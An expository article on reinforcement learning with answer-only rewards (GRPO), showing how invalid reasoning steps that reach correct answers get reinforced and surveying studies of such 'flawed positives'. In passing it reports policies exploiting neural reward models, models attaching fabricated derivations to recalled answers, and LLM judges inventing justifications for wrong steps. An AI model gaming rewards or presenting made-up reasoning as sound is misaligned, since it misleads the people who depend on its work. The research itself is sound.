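# How rewards for correct final answers reinforce flawed reasoning in language models

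## How does a reward for the final answer reach every reasoning step?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math and programming exercises. The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, and then a final answer. An answer checker, which may be a simple program or another model, compares that answer with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Grading only the answer and not the reasoning makes it practical to train on many thousands of problems, but it also means that an attempt with an invalid step earns the full reward as long as the final answer is right.

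An attempt of that kind is a flawed positive, because the final answer is correct but at least one step leading to it is invalid. Research papers often call this a "false positive", but they also use that term for a wrong answer that the answer checker accepts by mistake, which is a checker false positive. A better checker would remove checker false positives, but even a perfect one would accept a flawed positive, because its final answer is correct.

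A model can simplify 16/64 by dividing both numbers by 16, which gives 1/4. Striking out the 6 in both numbers also gives 1/4, but the method is invalid. Striking out the 3 in both numbers of 13/39, for example, gives 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3. There are 360 fractions below one, with two-digit numerators and denominators and no zeros, in which the last digit of the numerator equals the first digit of the denominator. Striking out that digit gives the correct value for only four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A model that strikes out the sixes therefore gets the right answer by luck, but a reward based only on the final answer is the same as if it had divided by 16.

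### From one reward to every token

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the model under training is a policy: a probability distribution over responses. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it produces the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. An outcome reward $R(y)$ is a score for the whole rollout that depends only on its final answer, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training aims to raise the expected reward,

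$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y),$$

which for a reward of 0 or 1 is just the probability of a correct answer.

To raise $J$, one needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ increases it fastest. Summing over every possible text is hopeless. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way around this, which rests on the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting it turns the sum into an average over rollouts that the policy itself writes:

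$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

We can estimate an average from samples. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples some rollouts, multiplies each one's gradient by its reward, and takes the mean. Methods of this family are called policy gradient methods.

A language model writes a response $y$ token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and each token depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

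$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ everything written before it. Putting this into the gradient gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more probable in its context. The reward is outside the sum, so it multiplies every term by the same number, whether the token belongs to a valid step, an invalid step or a polite opening phrase.

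If rewards also arrived during the reasoning, the multipliers could differ between tokens. A token cannot influence a reward that came before it, and Shen and colleagues show that earlier rewards contribute nothing to the expected gradient, so one can drop them from that token's multiplier. An outcome reward arrives only after the last token, so it stays in every token's multiplier.

### The group advantage

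In this raw form, the estimator is very noisy. It raises the probability of everything in a correct rollout and makes no update from a wrong one. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy does on the prompt on average. Training then uses the difference, called the advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from each position in the text. In a language model, the critic is usually about as large as the policy, and it has to learn accurate predictions for every token from a score that arrives only at the last one.

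Shao and colleagues did away with the critic in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts, scores them, and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

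Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts to simplify 16/64. Four end in the correct answer, 1/4, but one of those gets there by striking out the sixes. The other four end in something else. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 if it is computed by dividing by the group size, as Shen and colleagues do. A correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. GRPO gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, so the tokens that strike out the sixes get +1, the same as the tokens that properly divide by 16 in another correct rollout.

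Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the only reward comes at the end and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the advantage at position $t$ of rollout $i$ equals $R_i$ minus the group mean for every $t$. This is because the reward still to come is $R_i$ at every position, and all positions share the same baseline. They leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would rescale every advantage in a group by the same factor. GRPO therefore ranks rollouts against each other but doesn't rank the tokens within a rollout.

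Because the advantage is constant within a rollout, it factors out, and the update for a prompt becomes a weighted sum of whole rollouts:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the update depends on the contrast between right and wrong rollouts. This removes some of the undeserved credit. If all eight rollouts open with the same sentence, the four correct ones raise the probability of its tokens and the four wrong ones lower it by the same amount, so it doesn't change (leaving aside corrections for length). But only one rollout strikes out the sixes, and it is correct, so no wrong rollout offsets the credit for that step. If all eight had struck out the sixes, all would have been correct, every advantage would have been zero, and the prompt would not have changed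 the model.

Sampling more rollouts may not fill in the missing detail. Mishra and colleagues trained the Nemotron-4B model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and measured how many independent directions the rollouts in a group supply. They found about two, whether the group had two, four or eight rollouts, though they tested only one small model on one easy dataset. They conjecture that the number stays low because rollouts for the same prompt are too similar. The model still learned faster with larger groups, apparently because they gave a better estimate of the same few directions.

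### The clipped objective

In practice GRPO does not apply the plain policy gradient. It often takes several optimisation steps on one batch of rollouts, and after the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. *DeepSeekMath* therefore took over PPO's safeguard, and maximises the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_t m_{i,t} \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big).$$

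Here $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $m_{i,t}$ is what its $t$-th token adds to the total. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout, so it starts at 1 and changes during training. The ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is $\rho_{i,t}$ clipped to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where the developer chooses $\varepsilon$. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Dividing by $L_i$ and by the standard deviation has side effects on long answers and on hard or easy prompts.

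Taking the smaller of the two products limits how far the update pushes a token's probability in one batch. Suppose the policy gave the token that begins the strike a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the rollout, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the advantage is +1, the update raises that probability. Once it passes 0.12, the ratio exceeds 1.2, the clipped product is the smaller one, and the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is −1, the token stops contributing once its probability falls below 0.08. Ratios in the next batch are calculated from the new probabilities, so a token that keeps appearing in correct rollouts can keep becoming more likely.

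Clipping can make tokens of the same rollout contribute differently, but it does not assign credit to individual steps, as *Self-Credit* (2026) points out for a version of GRPO with separate upper and lower limits. Whether clipping affects a token depends on how far the token's probability has moved, and the probabilities of tokens in an invalid step can move as slowly as those in a valid one. On the first optimisation step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. The *DeepSeekMath* training run took only one such step per batch.

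### How uniform credit became the default

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model with seven billion parameters, using about 144,000 questions and 64 rollouts per question. A trained reward model supplied the rewards. The paper also described a variant in which a process reward model, which scores individual steps, gives tokens different advantages. The simpler form, without step scores, spread mainly because of DeepSeek-R1.

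*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained from a base model using only reinforcement learning. The rule-based reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. The developers placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. They avoided neural reward models, including those that score steps, because they had seen policies learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Over 10,400 training steps with 16 rollouts per question, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model trained with uniform credit can therefore get much better at reaching correct answers, whatever the effect on its reasoning.

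Giving every token in a response the same credit is still standard in 2026. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) reduces the difference between GRPO and PPO to how they construct the advantage, which GRPO typically holds constant along the response. *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on low-precision training that does not dispute uniform credit, presents the formula as standard background for work on reasoning models. Papers that propose replacing it, such as *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) and *DRACO* (2026), use it as their baseline. Uniform credit persists partly because estimating the value of each step can take much more compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such estimates by sampling continuations from partial solutions. Those continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and plain GRPO did better with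 the same amount of compute.

### What the broadcast gets right

Training maximises average reward, and giving the strike the same credit as a valid division is consistent with that objective. Among all rollouts that share the same text up to and including a given token, the average reward is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer from that point. This probability is the token's continuation value. The reward of a single rollout is a sample of that value, and Mishra and colleagues describe it as unbiased but with high variance, meaning that it is right on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the token leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 and their gradients therefore cancel.

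One can make this more exact. Let $V_t$ be the continuation value after $t$ tokens. At the start, $V_0$ is the policy's success rate on the prompt. At the end nothing is left to chance, and $V_T$ equals the reward. The difference between the two is the sum of the changes along the way:

$$R - V_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (V_t - V_{t-1}).$$

The change $V_t - V_{t-1}$ is the effect of token $t$ on the chance of success, and an ideal rule would credit the token with that amount. The broadcast instead credits it with the sum of all the changes. The changes before token $t$ were already settled when the policy chose it, so they act like a baseline and cancel on average. The changes after it average out to zero because $V_t$ already accounts for everything that may follow. Over enough rollouts, only the token's own change remains, so uniform credit pushes each token in proportion to what it contributed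 to the chance of a right answer.

That guarantee holds for the plain policy gradient, and GRPO departs from it somewhat. GRPO includes each rollout's own reward in the group mean, which multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 in a group of eight, without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by length and clipping can also change its direction, so the guarantee is best read as applying to the core of the method.

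The guarantee is still useful because training includes fractions other than 16/64. On 13/39, a rollout that strikes out the threes answers 1/9 and gets no reward. If half of its group is correct, every one of its tokens, including the strike, gets −1 and becomes less probable. A policy that struck out digits on all 360 fractions would be right on only four of them, about 1%. To the extent that the same parameters produce the strike on every fraction, the failures outweigh the lucky successes and training removes the habit. But the policy sees the prompt, so it could learn to strike out digits on 16/64 and divide properly on 13/39, and the objective would not penalize this.

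### Noise, and steps that help without being valid

Uniform credit leaves two problems, which the table below shows using two rollouts for 16/64. In this example, the policy starts with an even chance of success, and the continuation values are illustrative. The last column is the reward minus the baseline of 0.5. GRPO then divides this difference by the standard deviation, which doubles it to +1 or −1.

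| Rollout | Passage | Chance of a correct answer afterwards | Change due to the passage | Credit for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes out the sixes | "Let us simplify 16/64." | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 |
| | "Strike out the two sixes." | 0.98 | +0.48 | +0.50 |
| | "This leaves 1/4." | 1.00 | +0.02 | +0.50 |
| Divides, then slips | "Let us simplify 16/64." | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| | "Both numbers divide by 16." | 0.90 | +0.40 | −0.50 |
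| | "64 divided by 16 is 6." | 0.05 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| | "The answer is 1/6." | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

The second rollout shows the noise. Finding the common factor was correct and raised the chance of success to 0.90, yet its tokens get −0.50 because of a later mistake. Singh and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which a good set-up is penalised for a bad last step. *TACO* (2026) describes it for models that call tools such as a code interpreter. A call gets positive credit whenever the final answer is right, whether or not it helped, and a sound earlier step loses credit when a later call spoils the answer. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's credit into its own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens, and argues that the second part varies far more in long responses. The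 paper assumes this split for the sake of analysis, but the sum of changes above has the same form. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, where a response could run to tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all the credit a token received in a given rollout came from the contributions of other tokens.

This noise slows learning but does not favour invalid steps. Nine out of ten rollouts that find the common factor succeed and give that step +0.50, while one fails and gives it −0.50. The average is +0.40, the same as the change in the table. More rollouts, or a more precise way of measuring each step's contribution, would bring the estimate closer to +0.40.

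The strike in the first rollout, by contrast, received almost exactly the right credit, +0.50 for a true contribution of +0.48. The step is invalid, but on this prompt it raises the chance of a correct answer, and the objective has no other basis for judging it. Sampling a thousand more rollouts for 16/64 would only confirm the positive credit, as would a perfect estimate of every continuation value. Finer credit can therefore remove the noise, but if it still comes from final answers alone, it will still reward the invalid step.

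Training on other prompts can discourage the model from striking out digits, and how well this works depends on how often the shortcut fails on those prompts. Striking out digits is an easy case because it fails on 356 fractions out of 360. A harder case is the habit of assuming, without proof, that a symmetric expression takes its minimum where all the variables are equal. That guess is often correct in contest problems, so a model that relies on it may encounter too few problems where it fails for the penalties to outweigh the rewards.

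## How often do correct answers rest on flawed reasoning?

The effect of lucky shortcuts on training depends partly on how many correct solutions contain them, and researchers began counting before RLVR became common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in two main ways. They trained one version to imitate solutions that people had written for the training problems. They gave the other only five such solutions, as examples in its prompt. In each of several rounds, this version generated 96 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate those with the correct final answer. Like GRPO, this procedure, called expert iteration, reinforces every step of a solution that reaches the correct answer, but it doesn't penalise failed attempts.

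The two versions had similar error rates on final answers, 22.3% for the one that imitated people and 23.5% for the one with answer-only feedback. Annotators then checked 200 correct solutions from each and found mistakes in the reasoning of 11.4% of the imitation version's solutions and 19.8% of the other's. These figures are averages over raters who often disagreed. Counting a solution as flawed only when both raters found a mistake lowers the rates to 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting it when either did raises them to 18.0% and 31.7%. Because these ranges overlap, the gap is at most weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

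The gap between the two versions may also be partly due to their starting points. When Uesato and colleagues applied answer-only training to the model that had already learned from human solutions, the share of its correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, not a significant change. They note that the version with five examples made many reasoning errors in its early rounds, so answer-only feedback may have preserved existing errors more than it created new ones.

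Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Using it as the reward in place of the answer check cut the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, the reward model also chose among the samples. They suspect that the reward model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, but warn that this may not hold where wrong steps often lead to right answers.

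Models with no answer-based training also produce correct answers with flawed reasoning. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's Minerva models, reports a manual check of answers to 100 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The reasoning was incomplete or incorrect for about 8% of the correct answers overall and 30% of those at the hardest level, which had only 20 questions.

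### What counts as a flaw

Any count of flawed positives depends on what the annotators treat as an invalid step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find major mistakes, meaning steps that state something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, looked for the first false claim in solutions to physics problems but accepted plausible claims without proof. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, required every step to follow from the problem and the steps before it, so they counted a gap in the argument as a flaw. If a solution correctly guesses where a symmetric expression takes its minimum but doesn't prove it, Guo and colleagues would mark it as flawed, while Yeadon and colleagues might accept it.

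Reasoning models also write many false starts. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an abandoned approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list of types of flawed reasoning. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with outcome rewards and collected four responses to each of 170 competition and benchmark problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the categories, and four human annotators checked the responses and refined the list.

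| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$; the solution happens to be nonzero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares the rule true for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Follows a failing derivation with the correct value, without explanation | 21 |
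| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets $x = -5$ instead of $5$, but the problem asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

Models often guess at the decisive step of a solution, either by overgeneralising or by relying on an assumption they haven't verified. Claude 4 Sonnet, for instance, was asked to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. It found one pair by trial, tried a few others that failed, and concluded that there was only one. The count was right, but the model hadn't ruled out every other pair, which was the hard part of the problem.

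Errors can also cancel out. In one problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis, and the solver must undo six rounds. The outcome-trained Qwen model counted each of the three operations as a full round, so it undid only two rounds. Two rounds bring every point back to where it started, so undoing two gives the same point as undoing six.

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Forgetting to rule out $x = 0$, the most common fault in the list, is usually easy to repair. A solution with a miracle step has no derivation of the result to repair.

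### Recalled answers

Mang and colleagues analysed one response in which the model had to find all pairs of functions satisfying an equation. It tried two pairs, and each led to a contradiction. It then wrote down the correct pair, $f(n)=n$ and $g(n)=1$, without deriving it, checked the case $n=1$, and claimed that no other pair works. Mang and colleagues suspected that the model already had access to such answers, perhaps from its pretraining data, and attached reasoning to them.

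To test this, they made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems where the model had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems where its reasoning had other kinds of flaw. Chance alone can't explain rates this high, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time.

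The result shows that the model often has some access to the answer before it reasons, but not where that access comes from. A list of 64 candidates is long, and a model that can estimate the rough size of an answer will do better than random guessing. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor but call the link correlational. A more direct test would compare the model's results on problems published before and after its pretraining data was collected.

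### Rates in newer models

Flawed positives become more common as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models and asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the earliest error in each. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share containing an error was 3.5% on GSM8K and 18.8% on MATH. On two sets of olympiad-level problems, it was 32.2% (OlympiadBench) and 51.8% (Omni-MATH). *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern for a 72-billion-parameter mathematical model. It also found that flawed positives persist when a model draws more samples per problem. Larger models do not always have lower rates, since a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general model with 70 billion.

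Guo and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both of which had been through training with outcome rewards. Their dataset, MathOlympiadEval, includes 146 competition problems with a definite final answer. The models answered 117 correctly, and graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those cases, so about half were flawed positives. Logical fallacies and guesses were the main causes. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Answers to such problems are often easy to guess from small cases, while the proof is hard. (For problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset, the paper's text gives 57.7% as the flawed share, but its table shows that 57.7% of the correct answers were sound.)

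Stronger models do better but still sometimes reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which their small model had reached the correct answer only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 had flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers to these questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These rates are not typical, because the questions were chosen to invite correct answers with flawed reasoning. The annotators also found o4-mini's solutions so terse that they were hard to judge.

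In the most recent study in which humans checked the reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues gave 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained a false step. Solutions with unproved claims could still pass, so a stricter standard would probably give a higher figure.

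| Source | Models | Problems | Flawed share of correct answers | Training on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* | Minerva, 62 billion parameters | MATH | 8% | Before |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, imitating people | GSM8K | 11.4% | Before |
| Uesato and colleagues | 70 billion parameters, answer-only feedback | GSM8K | 19.8% | After, by expert iteration |
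| Zheng and colleagues | Twelve Qwen and Llama models | GSM8K to Omni-MATH | 3.5% to 51.8% | Mostly before |
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Competition problems | 50.4% | After |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Four mathematics benchmarks | 37.7% | After |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Physics | 15.6% | After, though full recipes are not public |

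These figures cannot show whether training on final answers makes reasoning worse, because the problems, the models and the definition of a flaw differ from row to row. In the closest to a fair comparison, Uesato and colleagues added answer-only training to the same model and the figure rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to settle the question.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report rates for mathematics, physics and chemistry, but they count solutions that don't use the ability the problem was meant to test, which is a broader category than flawed positives. In one example, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut, but it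 is not a flawed positive, because each step is valid and the final multiplication proves the answer.

By this broader measure, between 8.2% and 44.1% of frontier models' correct answers relied on shortcuts. In physics, 66% of the shortcuts involved guessing or recalling a formula instead of deriving it, and in chemistry, 60% involved guessing the answer and checking that it fitted the clues. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation, its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of problems it answered correctly without shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

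### Annotators and model judges

Expert annotators often disagree about where reasoning goes wrong. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. Their main study combined labels from physicists with labels from a debate between two language models. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. These decisions settled 16 of the 24 flawed positives, so the 15.6% figure depends heavily on one person's judgement.

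Zheng and colleagues had three annotators look for the earliest error in each solution, and added up to two more when the first three disagreed. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on its earliest error or agreed that it had none, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. These may include many of the hardest, and leaving them out could make the measured rate too high or too low.

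Expert time is expensive, so larger studies use language models as judges. These judges tend to grade a solution leniently when its answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a judge that solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and did not detect that the steps were in scrambled order. Another judge detected that the order was reversed, but made up a justification for it and gave full marks.

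Yeadon and colleagues measured how strongly judges depend on the answer by having eight models check the physics solutions with and without the certified correct answer. Knowing the answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, where balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of clean ones passed. However, the models got better at catching errors only in solutions with wrong answers. For flawed positives, which have correct answers but flawed reasoning, the share caught fell by 8 percentage points, although the uncertainty range includes a small improvement.

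They then gave seven of the judges false information about the answer. When told that a wrong solution's answer was correct, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often. When told that a sound solution's answer was wrong, they flagged it 58 points more often, and in most of the newly flagged solutions they placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. A judge that appears to check the steps may therefore be checking mainly whether the conclusion matches the answer it was given.

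Judges can also be too strict. Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect flawed positives, with a prompt that asked for errors, logical flaws and "imprecise points". On 859 correct answers with human labels, it caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed. It also flagged 93 that people had accepted, so about a quarter of its 388 flags were false alarms. The paper's reported F1 score of 0.90, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is for detecting sound solutions. The score for detecting flawed ones is 0.85. For the outcome-trained model, the flawed share is 45.9% by the judge's verdicts and 37.7% by human labels.

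Human annotators can be strict too. Uesato and colleagues give an example in which a character changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model works out that he uses six masks a day, writes the garbled sentence that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and then doubles the number for two days. The annotators counted this as flawed reasoning, but the calculation is sound, and reinforcing it does much less harm than reinforcing a guess.

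Ren and colleagues' reported shortcut rates could be too high or too low. They call the rates lower bounds because their judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed, but their figures also imply that it flagged about 17% of the solutions that the experts had accepted. A judge with those error rates would overstate any true rate below about 30%. The error rates may differ elsewhere, because the validation sample included extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged.

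Guo and colleagues had model judges check each step separately and look for listed types of error. This raised Qwen3-32B's F1 score at finding flawed solutions from 63% to 83%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score when it read each solution once.

### Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric

Mang and colleagues also tested whether scoring the reasoning would reduce flawed positives. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, and a small model learned to score responses against it. This score replaced the outcome reward of 0 or 1, and the rest of training stayed the same. Each response still received a single score, but a correct answer with a missing derivation no longer earned full marks.

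Miracle steps fell from 175 in the outcome-trained model to 50 in the rubric-trained one, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more chances for small slips. On the 2024 AIME, they drew 2,048 samples per problem and estimated how often a set of 1,024 would include at least one with a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. This estimate rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

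The drop in miracle steps needs careful interpretation because the count omits any in responses that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Mang and colleagues excluded these responses because the rubric reward could not have corrected them.

The human labels show a much smaller change. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 152 of 403 correct answers (37.7%) from the outcome-trained model and 153 of 457 (33.5%) from the rubric-trained model, a difference small enough to be due to chance in samples of this size. In these samples, the two models produced almost the same number of flawed solutions, but the rubric-trained model produced more sound ones (304 against 251).

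## Do answer rewards favour sound reasoning on average?

A solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one, but flawed reasoning also leads to many wrong answers, which training penalises. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these penalties outweigh the undeserved rewards. It proves that, under certain assumptions, GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

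### The theorem and its proof

Wen and colleagues sort the chains of thought that a policy writes for one prompt into sound and flawed. A sound chain contains the accurate and necessary reasoning that leads to the answer, and every other chain is flawed. The policy writes a sound chain with probability $p$. A sound chain ends in the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and a flawed one with probability $\beta$.

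The main assumption is that $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues call it the "Logic Prior" because they believe pretraining has given the model enough knowledge and logic to make it true. They also assume that the group contains both right and wrong answers, since otherwise every advantage is zero. Finally, they assume that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their expected values.

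The proof is short. The average reward on the prompt is

$$\mu = p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta.$$

A sound chain earns $\alpha$ on average, so its expected advantage is $(\alpha - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a flawed chain it is $(\beta - \mu)/\sigma$. Substituting the formula for $\mu$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed}] = -\frac{p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

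Since $\alpha > \beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that each update makes sound chains more likely and that $p$ therefore keeps rising.

Suppose 30% of the chains are sound, and that sound chains succeed 90% of the time and flawed ones 20% of the time. The average reward is $\mu = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$. Since rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)} \approx 0.49$. The expected advantage is then about +1.00 for a sound chain and −0.43 for a flawed one.

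These are averages over each class, and no single rollout receives them. Every rollout with a correct answer gets +1.20 and every rollout with a wrong answer gets −0.83. Flawed chains have a negative average because four out of five reach a wrong answer. The fifth reaches the correct answer, which makes it a flawed positive, and gets +1.20, the same as a sound chain with a correct answer. Flawed positives make up 0.14 of the 0.41 correct answers, or 34%. If sound chains always succeeded and flawed chains never did, there would be no flawed positives, and checking the answer would be as good as checking the reasoning. The expected advantages would then be +1.53 for sound chains and −0.65 for flawed ones.

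In the first version of their paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) described GRPO-style training as prioritising the logical integrity of the reasoning. Their proof uses nothing about logic, so it applies to any property associated with a higher chance of a correct answer, even if the property does not cause the success. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one such property. Reasoning models often continue to check an answer after they have reached it, and successful rollouts contain more of this checking than failed ones. Under uniform credit, the extra text gets the same positive advantage as the steps that produced the answer, whether or not it was needed.

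### A shortcut that succeeds more often than sound reasoning

The assumption $\alpha > \beta$ compares two averages, and flawed chains can differ greatly. Suppose the flawed chains in the example are of two kinds. One is a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from small cases on a problem where the guess happens to be right. It reaches the correct answer 95% of the time, more often than a full derivation, because a long derivation has more chances for error.

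| Kind of chain | Share of all chains | Chance of a correct answer | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 0.90 | +1.00 |
| Flawed, shortcut | 10% | 0.95 | +1.10 |
| Flawed, other | 60% | 0.075 | −0.68 |

The average success rate of the flawed chains is still 0.20, so the assumption and the theorem both hold. But the shortcut has a higher expected advantage than sound reasoning.

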